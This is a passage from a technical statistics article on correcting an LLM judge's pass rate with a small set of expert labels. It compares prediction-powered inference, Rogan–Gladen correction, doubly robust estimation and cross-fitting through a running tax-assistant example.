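| PPI | 1 | 0.668 | 0.019 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.56 | 0.679 | 0.027 |

The variance is lowest at a slope of 0.6, the true difference between the two acceptance rates, and rises with the square of the distance from that slope. PPI moves the estimate too far because it treats a pass as certain acceptance and a fail as certain rejection. The original version of PPI also averages the predictions over only the unlabelled items, which changes the estimate here from 0.668 to 0.669. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) notes, however, that this can reduce precision when the predictions are good.

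*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) multiplies the score by a factor λ, where λ = 0 gives the labelled mean and λ = 1 gives PPI. The best λ is the covariance of label and score divided by the variance of the score, which is 0.144/0.24 = 0.6 in the running example. (If the company averages the score over unlabelled responses only, it multiplies this by the unlabelled share, 0.95, and gets 0.57.) In practice, the company estimates λ from the labels, and with a nearly useless judge the result can be worse than the labelled mean. *No Free Lunch* (2025) finds that this tends to happen when the correlation between score and label is below about 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. For 500 labels, that threshold is about 0.045, far below the running example's correlation of 0.62.

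If the judge gives only two verdicts, one slope can describe any predictor based on them, so PPI++ is fully efficient. With more than two possible scores, the average label may not rise linearly with the score. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that scores each response 1, 2 or 3. The average true label was 1 for responses scored 1 and 2 for those scored 2, and they raised the average for those scored 3 from 3 to 9. At 3, the raw score was the ideal predictor and all the corrected estimators did equally well. Above 3, predictors that learned a separate average for each score, or a smooth curve, gave the narrowest intervals, followed by straight-line predictors and PPI++, and then PPI. With an average of 9 and 5% of items labelled, the variance formula gives an interval about 1.5 times as wide as the ideal predictor's for the best straight line and about 2.4 times as wide for PPI.

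Recalibrated versions of PPI therefore fit a curve from the score to the label. Landesberg and Narayan use *isotonic regression*, which finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the labels, and can add other features such as response length. Van der Laan and van der Laan prove that a predictor fitted this way has the lowest large-sample variance of any non-decreasing function of the score. They also show that fitting a straight line instead is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. An isotonic curve suits a judge whose scores are on the wrong scale but in the right order. It can't help much if the judge scores mediocre answers above excellent ones, because the ideal curve would then fall as well as rise.

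### The misclassification correction

Lee and colleagues correct the judge's pass rate in another way, with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Given the judge's two error rates, each value of V implies a particular pass rate, so one can work backwards from the pass rate to V:

estimate = (pass rate − share of bad responses passed) / (share of good responses passed − share of bad responses passed).

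In the sample, the judge passed 261 of the 324 responses that the accountant accepted (0.806) and 29 of the 176 that the accountant rejected (0.165). The estimate is (0.600 − 0.165)/(0.806 − 0.165), or 0.679.

The formula is correct in large samples but noisy, because it divides by the difference between the two shares. Applied to the 500 labelled responses alone, with their pass rate of 0.58, it would return the labelled mean exactly. Raising the pass rate by 0.02 then raises the estimate by 0.02/0.641, so the slope in the table is 1/0.641, or 1.56. This slope makes the standard error larger than the labelled mean's, so the company would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. Under uniform labelling, the formula has a smaller standard error than the labelled mean only if the squared correlation between judge and accountant exceeds one half, and here it is 0.385.

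Unlike the others, the Rogan–Gladen formula can use two error rates estimated on a separate set of responses with a different share of good ones, provided that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both sets. But Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen shows that a judge's error rates can differ a lot between models.

Chen and colleagues prove a ranking of these methods by large-sample variance for 0/1 labels, a 0/1 judge that does better than chance, and uniform labelling. The estimator based on φ, PPI++ with the best λ and the maximum likelihood estimate tie for the lowest variance, followed by PPI and then Rogan–Gladen. This order follows from the slopes. The best slope is a difference between two probabilities, so it is at most 1. The Rogan–Gladen slope is 1 divided by a difference between two probabilities, so it is at least 1. PPI's slope is exactly 1, so it always lies between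 the other two.

Their simulation tests how well this large-sample result holds with realistic numbers of labels. Each simulated study had 2,000 items, of which 20, 100 or 200 were labeled on average. The true share of good responses ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judge was right on 60%, 70% or 80% of good responses and on 60%, 70% or 80% of bad ones. The team ran every combination 1,000 times. The 90% intervals from all the corrected estimators contained the true value about 90% of the time, or more often for Rogan–Gladen. The intervals from φ and PPI++ were typically 35–55% narrower than those from PPI. When the judge was 60% accurate on both kinds of response, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly 10 times as wide as those from φ. With only 20 labels, as few as three may be for good responses, which is too few to measure how often the judge passes them.

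They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They took 414 to 494 votes for each of three pairs of models, with Claude Opus 4 in every pair, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In each of 1,000 random splits, the estimators got the human votes for 10% of the comparisons and only the judge's verdicts for the rest.

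| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Estimator from φ, PPI++, maximum likelihood | 0.27–0.30 |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

The order matches the theorem's prediction. A Rogan–Gladen interval covers most of the range from 0 to 1, so it gives almost no information about which model people prefer. The intervals are this wide because the judges were weak. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the judge picked Claude only about 14 percentage points more often when people had preferred it than when they hadn't, so the formula multiplied errors in the judge's pick rate by about 7.

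However, the test doesn't show that the judges were worth using, because the comparison leaves out the labelled mean. With 41 to 49 labels, the usual formula gives that mean a 90% interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the best intervals in the table. With judges this weak and so few labels, there was little any correction could gain.

### Where the formula comes from

Survey statisticians had the estimator long before machine learning researchers did. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that PPI for an average is algebraically identical to the *difference estimator*, which Cassel and colleagues published in 1976. PPI++ has the same formula as the *generalized regression estimator*, also from survey statistics. Survey researchers typically have census or administrative records on a whole population and interview a sample of it. They predict each person's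 answer from the records, then correct the average prediction using the residuals from the sample.

Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao generalised the idea in 1994 for regression with missing data. They let the chance of observing a value depend on the other features and worked out the most efficient correction. PPI is the special case with uniform labelling and a ready-made predictor. The original PPI paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledges both precursors and adds methods for medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients that work with any black-box predictor. Mozer also credits PPI with accessible software, and argues that its users could borrow from the survey literature's work on allocating labels.

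Survey statisticians usually estimate the average over a fixed list of items, while PPI and the variance formula above treat the items as a sample from a larger population and estimate that population's average. If the company only wants to know how good these particular 10,000 responses are, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.138/500), or 0.0162. If it wants to know how good responses would be across all the questions customers might ask, the standard error is 0.0169. These are close because the company has 20 times as many responses as labels. If half of the responses were labeled, the two standard errors would differ much more.

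## Double robustness and its limits

The estimator takes a surrogate predictor and label propensities as inputs, and either can be wrong. Let m̂(W) and ê(W) be the predictor and propensities that the evaluator uses, and let m(W) and e(W) be the true average label and true propensity among items with features W. The estimator is doubly robust because its large-sample bias is a product of the errors in m̂ and ê.

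To see this, take all the items with the same W. A share e(W) of them get labels, and each labelled item adds its residual times 1/ê(W). If labelling is random given W, the residuals average m(W) − m̂(W). On average, then, these items contribute

m̂(W) + (e(W) / ê(W)) × (m(W) − m̂(W)).

They ought to contribute m(W). Subtracting m(W) and averaging over all items gives

bias = E[ (e(W) / ê(W) − 1) × (m(W) − m̂(W)) ].

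The first factor is zero for every W if the propensities are right, and the second is zero for every W if the predictor is right. The bias is also zero if each is right wherever the other is wrong, for example if the predictor is right for passed responses and the propensities are right for failed ones.

### Four combinations

The selective design gives the company 120 labels on passed responses (108 accepted) and 380 on failed ones (114 accepted). Suppose an analyst who doesn't know about the selection assumes that every response had a 5% chance of being labeled. The analyst might also use the poor predictor from before, which gives 0.8 after a pass and 0.5 after a fail.

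| Predictor | Propensities | Plug-in estimate | Correction | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (0.9 and 0.3) | Right (2% and 9.5%) | 0.660 | 0 | 0.660 | 0.019 |
| Wrong (0.8 and 0.5) | Right | 0.680 | −0.020 | 0.660 | 0.020 |
| Right | Wrong (5% for all) | 0.660 | 0 | 0.660 | 0.019 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.680 | −0.128 | 0.552 | 0.021 |

The poor predictor's residuals add up to 108 − 96 = 12 on the passed responses and 114 − 190 = −76 on the failed ones. With the right weights, 50 and 10.53, the weighted total is 600 − 800 = −200, and dividing by 10,000 gives a correction of −0.020. With a weight of 20 on every response, the total is −1,280 and the correction is −0.128, more than six times too large. The right predictor's residuals add up to zero in each group, so the correction is zero with either set of weights.

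When both inputs are wrong, the usual interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.59 and misses the true value by a wide margin. Skipping the correction would have been better, because the plug-in estimate was only 0.02 too high. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate with the same wrong propensities is 0.444, which is even worse than the corrected estimate.

The estimate can still be unbiased when both the predictor and the propensities are wrong. For example, a predictor with values of 0.8 and 0.2 is too low by 0.1 in both groups, but with the 5% propensities the two groups' biases are −0.036 and +0.036, which cancel. An analyst who doesn't know the true values can't count on this coincidence.

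### Three claims with one name

Statisticians use "doubly robust" for several claims, the weakest of which is *consistency*, meaning that the estimate approaches V as the data grow if either input is right. The usual formal definition, which Tsiatis and Davidian (2007) give in *Comment*, also requires the estimate's distribution to approach a normal curve. In that definition, each input comes from a parametric model, a formula with a fixed number of unknown coefficients. A model is right if some choice of coefficients reproduces the truth exactly.

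Machine learning methods don't fix the formula in advance. Their predictions may approach the truth as the data grow, but usually more slowly than a correct parametric model's would. The second claim is about this case, where both inputs are improving and neither is exact. The size of the bias is at most

(typical size of e/ê − 1) × (typical size of m − m̂),

where "typical size" means the root mean square over items. If the labelled share stays fixed, the standard error shrinks like 1/√N, so the bias becomes negligible if this product shrinks faster than that. It's enough for each factor to shrink faster than N^(−1/4), a condition that Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) mention in *Comment*. With 10,000 items, 1/√N is 0.01 and N^(−1/4) is 0.1, so each input can have much larger errors than the final estimate can. One input can also be worse if the other is better.

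When labels are scarce, the standard error depends mainly on n instead of N, and the percentage error in the propensities matters for the bias. Suppose labelling was roughly uniform at 5%, and the estimated propensities are typically off by a fifth and the predictor by 0.05. The bias is then at most 0.01. With 500 labels, the standard error is 0.017, so a nominal 95% interval would still contain the true value about 91% of the time, even in the worst case.

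The third claim is that the confidence intervals are valid, which doesn't follow from consistency alone. Suppose the propensities stay wrong however much data there is, and the predictor's error shrinks like N^(−1/4). The estimate is still consistent, but with 16 times as much data, its bias halves while its standard error falls to a quarter, so the bias doubles relative to the standard error.

| Amount of data | Bias, in standard errors | Coverage of the 95% interval |
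|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 92% |
| 16 times as much | 1 | 83% |
| 256 times as much | 2 | 48% |

The standard error can be wrong too. Tsiatis and Davidian note that if both models are right, how the analyst fits them doesn't affect the estimate's large-sample behaviour. If only one is right, the fitting method does affect that behaviour, and a standard error that treats the fitted models as fixed can leave out this effect.

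### When the evaluator controls the labelling

If the company draws the labels itself and records the propensities, then ê = e, and the bias is exactly zero at any sample size for any predictor chosen without looking at the labels. Interval estimation is also easier. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that with known weights and cross-fitting, which keeps each label out of the predictor used for its own residual, the predictor only has to converge, however slowly, to some fixed function, even a wrong one.

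So a correct predictor protects the estimate mainly when someone else did the labelling or when the labelling didn't follow the design. Say the company draws 500 responses uniformly, but the accountant runs out of time and returns labels for only half of the failed ones, chosen at random. The true propensities are 2.5% for failed responses and 5% for the rest. If the analyst still uses 5% for both, the poor predictor gives 0.70, an error of 0.04. A predictor that is off by only 0.02 on failed responses would reduce the error to 0.004. In this case the company could also correct the propensities, because it knows which labels came back.

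### Kang and Schafer's objection

Bang and Robins (2005) recommended doubly robust estimators for routine use because they give the analyst "two chances to get nearly correct inferences". In *Demystifying Double Robustness*, Kang and Schafer (2007) asked what happens when both models are slightly wrong, as they usually are when nobody controlled which data went missing.

They simulated a population in which the average of Y is 210. Half of the items have labels, and those average 200. Four hidden variables determine both Y and the propensity. The analyst sees only four distorted versions of them, such as the exponential of half the first variable, and fits a linear regression for Y and a logistic regression for the propensity. Both models are wrong, but they appear to fit well. In a sample of 200 items, the regression explained 81% of the variance in the labels, and the residuals showed no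 obvious problem. Each model's fitted values correlated at about 0.9 with those from the correct model.

The table gives the root mean squared errors over 1,000 simulated samples of 1,000 items. The weighting estimate is the self-normalised one.

| Which models are right | Plug-in | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.17 | 1.81 | 1.17 |
| Only the predictor | 1.17 | 12.10 | 1.49 |
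| Only the propensities | 1.72 | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| Neither | 1.72 | 12.10 | 157.21 |

The first three rows match the theory's predictions. In the last row, the doubly robust estimate's error is about 90 times that of the plug-in estimate from the same wrong regression. A few extreme samples account for much of this, but even the median error was 5.32, against 1.15 for the plug-in. More data didn't help, since the doubly robust estimate's root mean squared error was lower, at 12.96, with only 200 items. Kang and Schafer tried several other ways of combining the two models, and none beat the plug-in estimate when both were wrong.

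Robins and colleagues attributed the poor estimates to the weights. When they reran the simulation, a single item caused one sample to give an estimate of −2,213 for a mean of 210. The item's weight should have been 38.7, but the wrong propensity model made it 17,068, so the average over 1,000 items included about 17 times that item's residual. Removing that sample and one other cut the variance of the estimates from about 6,850 to 890. Tan (2007), in *Comment*, explains that a small error in a small propensity can greatly change the weight. Estimating a propensity of 0.01 as 0.001 is an error of only 0.009, but it makes the weight ten times too large. Robins and a co-author had warned in 2000 that plug-in estimates may be preferable when weights vary this much, though the 2005 recommendation didn't repeat the warning.

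Robins and colleagues also argued that the plug-in estimate had been lucky, or that Kang and Schafer had picked a case that suited it. They kept the same population but swapped the labelled and unlabelled items. With both models wrong, the plug-in now had a mean squared error of 26.6, while the doubly robust versions ranged from 8.9 to 11.5. (The plain Horvitz–Thompson estimate, the worst performer in the original simulation, beat them all with 6.4.)

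In *Rejoinder* (2007), Kang and Schafer denied cherry-picking the simulation. They had modelled it on a real study of dieting and body mass among adolescent girls, fixed the criteria beforehand, and expected the doubly robust methods to perform best. They said the plug-in succeeded because the regression's errors, though large, followed a similar pattern in labelled and unlabelled items and mostly cancelled. In the swapped version, the regression overpredicted throughout the unlabelled group. A plot of the residuals against the estimated propensities reveals the problem, and adding propensity terms to the regression reduced the plug-in's mean squared error to 7.7.

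Both sides had a point, and they disagreed less than their tone suggests. Kang and Schafer showed that two nearly correct models don't offer the same protection as one correct model. Robins and colleagues showed that no estimator reliably performs best when the weights are extreme and both models are wrong. Tsiatis and Davidian made much the same point, that one could just as easily build a simulation in which the plug-in estimator does badly.

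### What carries over to designed labelling

An evaluator who sets the probability of labeling each item knows the weights and doesn't have to estimate them, so an item that should have a weight of 38.7 gets it. The relevant results are therefore those with a correct propensity model and a wrong predictor. These are their root mean squared errors in Robins and colleagues' two simulations, again with 1,000 items.

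| | Plug-in, wrong predictor | Doubly robust, both wrong | Doubly robust, only the predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 1.7 | 84 | 1.7 |
| Labelled and unlabelled swapped | 5.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

With the right propensity model, the doubly robust estimate matches the plug-in's error in the case that favours the plug-in and has a third of the plug-in's error in the other case. This is a good reason to use it in a designed study, where the evaluator can't tell in advance which case applies.

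But correct propensities can still be too small. Yang, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, simulated medical studies of 500 patients, about 40% of them treated, with a true treatment effect of 1. They paired a correct propensity model with a wrong outcome model, which corresponds to the surrogate predictor. When treated and untreated patients were fairly similar, the doubly robust estimate had a root mean squared error of 0.14, against 0.40 for regression alone. When the two groups were very different, some propensities were close to 0 or 1. The doubly robust estimate was then almost unbiased, but its error was 2.11, about twice the regression's 1.09. Excluding patients with extreme propensities reduced the doubly robust error to 0.19. This worked so well partly because the simulated treatment had the same effect on everyone, so the exclusions didn't change the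 right answer. Dropping the inheritance tax questions would change the right answer for the tax assistant.

A company could create the same problem through its choice of propensities. Suppose it is confident about 1,000 of the passed responses and gives each a propensity of 0.001. It expects to label one of them, with a weight of 1,000. Even with the right prediction, 0.9, an accepted response would raise the estimate by 0.01 and a rejected one would lower it by 0.09. These errors average out to zero, so the estimate is unbiased. But a rejected response would be labeled in only about one study in ten. In the other nine, the data would not show how large the error could be, and the calculated standard error would be too small.

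Tsiatis and Davidian suggest a hybrid that uses the prediction without a correction wherever the propensity is below a threshold. For the company, that would mean relying on the judge alone for those 1,000 responses. The hybrid is unnecessary if the company sets a minimum propensity in advance.

How the evaluator combines the inputs also matters. Robins and colleagues show that, even with known propensities, no exactly unbiased estimator of the average of a 0/1 label is guaranteed to stay within the range of the observed labels. They prefer to give up exact unbiasedness when the weights vary a lot. One option is to fit a regression with an intercept, weighting each label by 1/e(W). The weighted residuals then add up to zero, as in targeted maximum likelihood, so no correction is needed. In Kang and Schafer's simulation with right propensities and a wrong predictor, this version had an error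 of 1.35, against 1.75 for the standard doubly robust estimate. With both wrong, the errors were 3.33 and 157. Under uniform labelling the weights are all equal, so the residuals of an ordinary regression with an intercept already add up to zero.

### Selection on unobserved quality

The product formula assumes that labels are missing at random. Kang and Schafer call this assumption the foundation of doubly robust methods and say that it is unrealistic in many applications. If it fails, the labelled items with features W have an average label m_L(W) that differs from m(W), and the bias becomes

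E[ m_L(W) − m(W) ] + E[ (e(W) / ê(W) − 1) × (m_L(W) − m̂(W)) ].

No change to the propensities can remove the first term, and a predictor fitted to the labels will estimate m_L instead of m.

When the accountant skips half of the responses they would have rejected, the adjusted estimate is 0.75 instead of 0.66. The company can calculate the share of each group that was labeled, 4.75% and 3.25%, so it has the right e(W). It can also perfectly fit the acceptance rates among the labeled responses, 94.7% and 46.2%, but the doubly robust estimate is still 0.75.

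Even a correct predictor doesn't help. If the company had learned the true rates, 0.9 and 0.3, from an earlier random audit, its plug-in estimate would be 0.66. But the correction would push the estimate back up to 0.75, because the residuals on the returned labels are too high on average.

Comparing estimates does not help here either. Robins and colleagues suggest fitting many propensity models and many predictors and checking whether the estimates agree, which can expose a wrong model. In this case, the plug-in estimate from the fitted rates, the weighted estimate and the doubly robust estimate are all 0.75.

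## Cross-fitting the surrogate predictor

When the propensities are known, the estimate is unbiased for any predictor the evaluator chose without looking at the labels. But the labels are also the best data for training a predictor, and a company with only 500 of them won't want to set many aside. *Cross-fitting* lets it use every label for both training and correction, by computing each residual with a predictor that wasn't trained on that label.

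Suppose the company adds the full text of each response to W and trains a predictor so flexible that it amounts to a lookup table, returning the accountant's verdict for labelled responses and the judge's verdict for the rest. Suppose also that the 500 labelled responses are perfectly representative, so the judge passed 300 of them and the accountant accepted 330. The plug-in estimate then counts 330 acceptances among the labelled responses and 5,700 passes among the other 9,500, or 6,030/10,000 = 0.603. Every residual is zero, so the correction is zero too, and the final estimate is almost as bad as the judge's raw pass rate. With no variance in the residuals, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.593 to 0.613 and misses the true value of 0.66. Chernozhukov and colleagues use this kind of predictor, which reproduces its training labels exactly, to show how reusing labels can defeat the correction.

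Simpler predictors also make the correction zero when labelling is uniform and the residuals come from the training data. With least squares, an intercept makes the training residuals sum to zero. In isotonic regression, each flat step of the curve is the average of the labels on that step, so, as Landesberg and Narayan note, the curve's average over the labelled responses equals the labelled mean. With unequal propensities, the weighted residuals of an ordinary regression don't generally sum to zero, but they do if 1/e(W) is one of the regressors.

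A zero correction can be harmless, as it is when the predictor consists of two acceptance rates. The harm comes from overfitting, which makes training residuals smaller than the errors on new items. For a least-squares fit of p coefficients to n labels, the average squared training residual is about (1 − p/n) times the true noise variance. With 500 labels, it is about 0.4% too small for two coefficients and 20% too small for 100.

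### The algorithm

1. Split the labelled items at random into K folds, for example five folds of 100 responses. Put all responses to the same prompt in the same fold.
2. For each fold, train a predictor on the labels in the other folds. This gives five predictors, each trained on 400 labels.
3. For each labelled item, subtract the prediction of the predictor that didn't train on its fold from the oracle label. This is the *held-out residual*.
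4. For each of the N items, average the K predictors' values. The mean of these averages over all items is the plug-in estimate.
5. Divide each held-out residual by the item's label propensity, add up the results, divide by N, and add this correction to the plug-in estimate.

In symbols,

estimate = (1/N) × Σ m̄(W) + (1/N) × Σ (R / e(W)) × (Y − m₋ₖ(W)),

where m̄ is the average of the K predictors and m₋ₖ is the one trained without the item's own fold. With the lookup table, the two kinds of residual give very different answers.

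| | Training residuals | Held-out residuals, five folds |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Average residual | 0 | 0.060 |
| Estimate | 0.603 | 0.662 |
| Standard error from the usual formula | 0.005 | 0.019 |

A lookup table fitted without a response's label returns the judge's verdict for that response. The held-out residuals therefore add up to 330 − 300 = 30, or 0.06 per label. Cross-fitting makes the interval valid, but it doesn't make the lookup table a good predictor. The estimate is about as precise as PPI with the judge's raw verdict.

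The propensities are required in step 5 and can also help in step 2. A simple curve can't fit well everywhere, and its errors add the most variance where propensities are low, because the weights there are large. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the predictor that minimises the variance of the weighted residuals. For least squares, this means weighting each training label by 1/e(W)² and allowing for a constant shift in the weighted residuals. If the company labels 2% of passed responses and 9.5% of failed ones, each label on a passed response counts about 23 times as much as one on a failed response. These weights make no difference if the predictor has a separate value for each verdict.

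Keeping all answers to a prompt in the same fold matters when several policies answer the same questions, as in Landesberg and Narayan's test. Suppose one policy's answer to an unusually hard question is in the training folds and another's is in the held-out fold. A flexible predictor may learn from the first answer to predict a low rating for the second, which it couldn't do for a new question of the same difficulty. The held-out residuals would then be too small again. The company should also keep near-duplicate questions in the same fold, such as several from one customer about the same tax return.

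### Why it works

Given the labels in the other folds, the predictor for the held-out fold is a fixed function that wasn't trained on the held-out labels. The argument for fixed predictors therefore shows that each fold's estimate is unbiased. Their average is unbiased too, even though the overlapping training sets make the estimates dependent. The argument doesn't depend on how the predictor was built, so the company can use boosted trees or a fine-tuned language model without limiting its complexity.

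Without folds, the theory does need such limits, and Chernozhukov and colleagues give two options. One restricts the variety of functions that the training method can produce. The other restricts how much the prediction for an item changes when the evaluator replaces that item in the training set. The typical change must shrink faster than 1/√n, which is about 0.045 for 500 labels. An acceptance rate based on 300 passed responses moves by at most 1/300, or about 0.003, when one label changes, but the lookup table's prediction can jump from 0 to 1 however many labels there are.

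*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) proves that the cross-fitted estimate is exactly unbiased under uniform labelling, and Chernozhukov and colleagues extend this to known unequal weights. The result holds at any sample size, but both proofs assume that the items in the plug-in average are separate from the labelled ones. In the tax example, the 10,000 responses include the 500 labelled ones, and each label is in four of the five lookup tables, so the estimate above is 0.662 instead of 0.660.

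The company can remove this small bias by assigning all 10,000 responses, including the unlabelled ones, to folds and predicting each response's label only with the predictor trained without its fold. For any response, the average of m₋ₖ(W) + (R/e(W)) × (Y − m₋ₖ(W)) over the labelling draw is then exactly Y, provided the company draws labels independently or, under uniform labelling, draws a fixed number from each fold. With the lookup table, the plug-in estimate becomes 0.600 and the final estimate 0.660.

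The usual interval requires the estimate to follow a normal curve, which unbiasedness doesn't guarantee. Suppose an erratic training method ignores the judge in half of all studies and learns the right acceptance rates in the other half. The estimates would be unbiased, but they would follow a mixture of two normal curves, with standard errors of 0.021 and 0.017. Zrnic and Candès rule this out with a stability condition. As the number of labels n grows, predictors trained on different samples must approach their common average, up to a constant shift. If the number of folds K is fixed, they can approach it at any rate, even if that average converges to a wrong function. If K grows with n, as it does when every label is its own fold, the variance of the difference between a predictor and the average must shrink faster than 1/K.

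Lee and Kim use a more conventional condition, that the predictor converges to the true average label E[Y | W]. This assumes more about the predictor's limit, but the estimate then reaches the lowest possible large-sample variance. Their condition also doesn't require any particular rate of convergence, unlike the product-rate condition for estimated propensities.

### Cross-fitting compared with a single split

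An evaluator with no ready-made predictor could train one on some of the labels and use the rest for the correction, but this is wasteful. If the company trains on 250 of its 500 labels, the remaining 250 give a standard error of 0.024 even with the ideal predictor, worse than the labelled mean's 0.021. Training on 50 labels would allow a standard error of 0.018 at best, but the predictor would be noisier. The company could instead split the labels in half, compute one estimate, swap the halves to compute a second, and average the two. This is cross-fitting with two folds.

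The idea is much older than PPI, and Chernozhukov and colleagues trace it to a 1986 paper by Schick. Zrnic and Candès brought it to PPI under the name *cross-prediction* and compared it with a single split. In their simulations, boosted trees predicted the label from two features, with 10,000 unlabelled items and 100 to 1,000 labelled ones. Cross-prediction used ten folds, and the single split used half of the labels for training. The table gives the standard deviation of the lower end of the 90% interval across trials with 100 labels.

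| Share of the label's variance the features could explain | Labelled mean | Single split | Cross-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Half | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| All | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Cross-prediction was more stable than the single split in every row, and its intervals were narrower. But when the features were useless, the labelled mean was better than both. Cross-prediction had the same advantage over splitting in real data. Zrnic and Candès fine-tuned an image classifier to estimate the share of spiral galaxies from 10,000 labelled and about 157,000 unlabelled images. The standard deviation of the interval's lower end was 0.0029 with cross-prediction, 0.0036 with a single split and 0.0037 with labels alone. In census data on income, cross-prediction gave the narrowest intervals, and the single split gave wider intervals than labels alone.

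In a study of Amazon deforestation from satellite images, they also tried training on all the labels and reusing them for the correction. The resulting intervals were narrower but contained the true value less than 90% of the time. The shortfall was moderate and shrank as the number of labels rose from 319 to 957.

### How much reuse hurts with few labels

Lee and Kim (2026) show in simulations that the shortfall can be much larger. They generated labels from two wiggly curves plus noise and fitted the labels with kernel ridge regression, a flexible smoothing method. They repeated each setting 10,000 times and used five folds for cross-fitting. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

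| Labels | Items | First curve, no folds | First curve, five folds | Second curve, no folds | Second curve, five folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 57.9% | 91.7% | 41.8% | 91.3% |
| 100 | 500 | 84.4% | 93.7% | 70.0% | 93.4% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 87.1% | 94.0% | 78.6% | 93.4% |
| 600 | 2,000 | 94.5% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 95.3% |

Using folds barely changed the estimates. For the first curve with 50 labels, the root mean squared error was 0.55 without folds and 0.56 with them. Without folds, the correction was always zero because the fitted curves included an intercept, but the plug-in estimate happened to have little bias under uniform labelling. The problem without folds was the standard error, which gave intervals that were 0.83 wide on average, compared with 1.97 with folds.

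Cross-fitting can't make up for a predictor that is too flexible for the number of labels. For the second curve with 50 labels, the cross-fitted estimate had a root mean squared error of 0.51, compared with 0.23 for the labelled mean. In Lee and Kim's results for this curve, cross-fitting was still slightly worse than the labelled mean at 200 labels, although they conclude that it was consistently better. A company with 50 labels would do better with two acceptance rates or a straight line.

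Lee and Kim also propose avoiding folds by fitting the predictor once and enlarging the standard error to account for the fit's flexibility. In the first simulation, this gave 90.7% coverage with 50 labels and 93.6% with 100, about the same as cross-fitting. Cross-fitting works the same way for every training method, but this adjustment has to be derived separately for each, and they derive it only for kernel ridge regression.

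Chernozhukov and colleagues tested cross-fitting on data from a trial of cash payments, using Claude Opus 4.6 to predict participants' outcomes from their survey answers. They kept about 100 labels in the group that received large payments and 200 in the comparison group. They used ten folds and combined several training methods, including boosted trees. On average across 14 outcomes, the 95% intervals contained the full study's result 94.7% to 94.8% of the time, compared with 95.0% for Claude's predictions without any fitting.

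### How many folds

More folds leave more labels for training each predictor but require more training runs. With least squares, estimating p coefficients raises the variance of the held-out residuals by a fraction of about p divided by the number of training labels. With five coefficients, the standard error rises by roughly these amounts compared with knowing the best coefficients.

| Labels | Two folds | Five folds | Ten folds |
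|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 6% | 5% |
| 200 | 2.5% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

With 50 labels, ten folds are a sensible choice because each predictor trains on 45 labels, compared with 25 under two folds, and small models train almost instantly. With 200 labels, five and ten folds are nearly equivalent. With 1,000, the number of folds hardly affects precision unless the predictor is very flexible, so it can be chosen based on training time. Zrnic and Candès used ten folds in most of their experiments but only three for the galaxy images, where each fold required fine-tuning the image classifier again.

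With few labels, it also helps to give each fold the same mix of passed and failed responses, so that no training set is short of either. The random split adds a little noise, which the company can reduce by averaging the estimates from several splits. It should fix the number of splits in advance, so that nobody can choose the number that gives the most flattering result.

### Refitting on all the labels

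Landesberg and Narayan change step 4. They train one more predictor on all the labels and use it for the plug-in estimate, but still compute the residuals with the held-out predictors. They do this because the full fit is less noisy than a predictor trained on four fifths of the labels. The gain over averaging the five predictors is usually small, because the average also uses every label.

Refitting makes the estimate slightly biased, because the two parts of the formula then use predictors trained on different numbers of labels. This matters most for training methods that start from a guess and adjust it as labels arrive. Suppose a predictor starts with an average of 0.60, the judge's pass rate, and gives that guess as much weight as 100 labels. Its average prediction is 0.648 after 400 representative labels and 0.650 after 500. The held-out residuals average 0.660 − 0.648 = 0.012, so refitting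 gives 0.650 + 0.012 = 0.662, while averaging the fold predictors gives 0.660. The bias is about an eighth of a standard error, and using ten folds would roughly halve it. Lee and Kim's large-sample theory allows either choice.

In a second paper, *MEC*, Lee and Kim (2026) adjust the weights on the held-out residuals. The new weights must add up to N, and the weighted sum of the held-out predictions must equal the sum of the predictions over all items. The predictions then cancel out of the formula, leaving a weighted average of the labels.

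In the earlier sample of 290 passed and 210 failed responses, the poor predictor (0.8 and 0.5) gave 0.654 with the standard weights of 20. The adjusted weights, 20.7 for passed responses and 19.0 for failed ones, give 0.660, the same as with the right acceptance rates. In general, the adjustment corrects for predictions that are all too high or too close together, much as PPI++ does.

### When folds are unnecessary

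A predictor that is the average label in each of a few groups doesn't need folds. The average of randomly chosen labels in a group is an unbiased estimate of that group's true average, so the post-stratified estimate is unbiased as long as every group has labels. Splitting the labels would only make the group averages noisier. But with 50 labels and 25 groups, defined by topic and verdict, some groups would probably have no labels. Even if each group had two labels, the average squared training residual would be only half the noise variance.

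Isotonic regression on a single score is an intermediate case. Non-decreasing curves are restricted enough that reusing the labels does no harm in large samples. Van der Laan and van der Laan show that replacing each value of the fitted curve with the true average label at that value wouldn't reduce the large-sample variance. With few labels, the curve can still follow individual labels too closely, and isotonic regression is fast, so there's little reason to skip cross-fitting.

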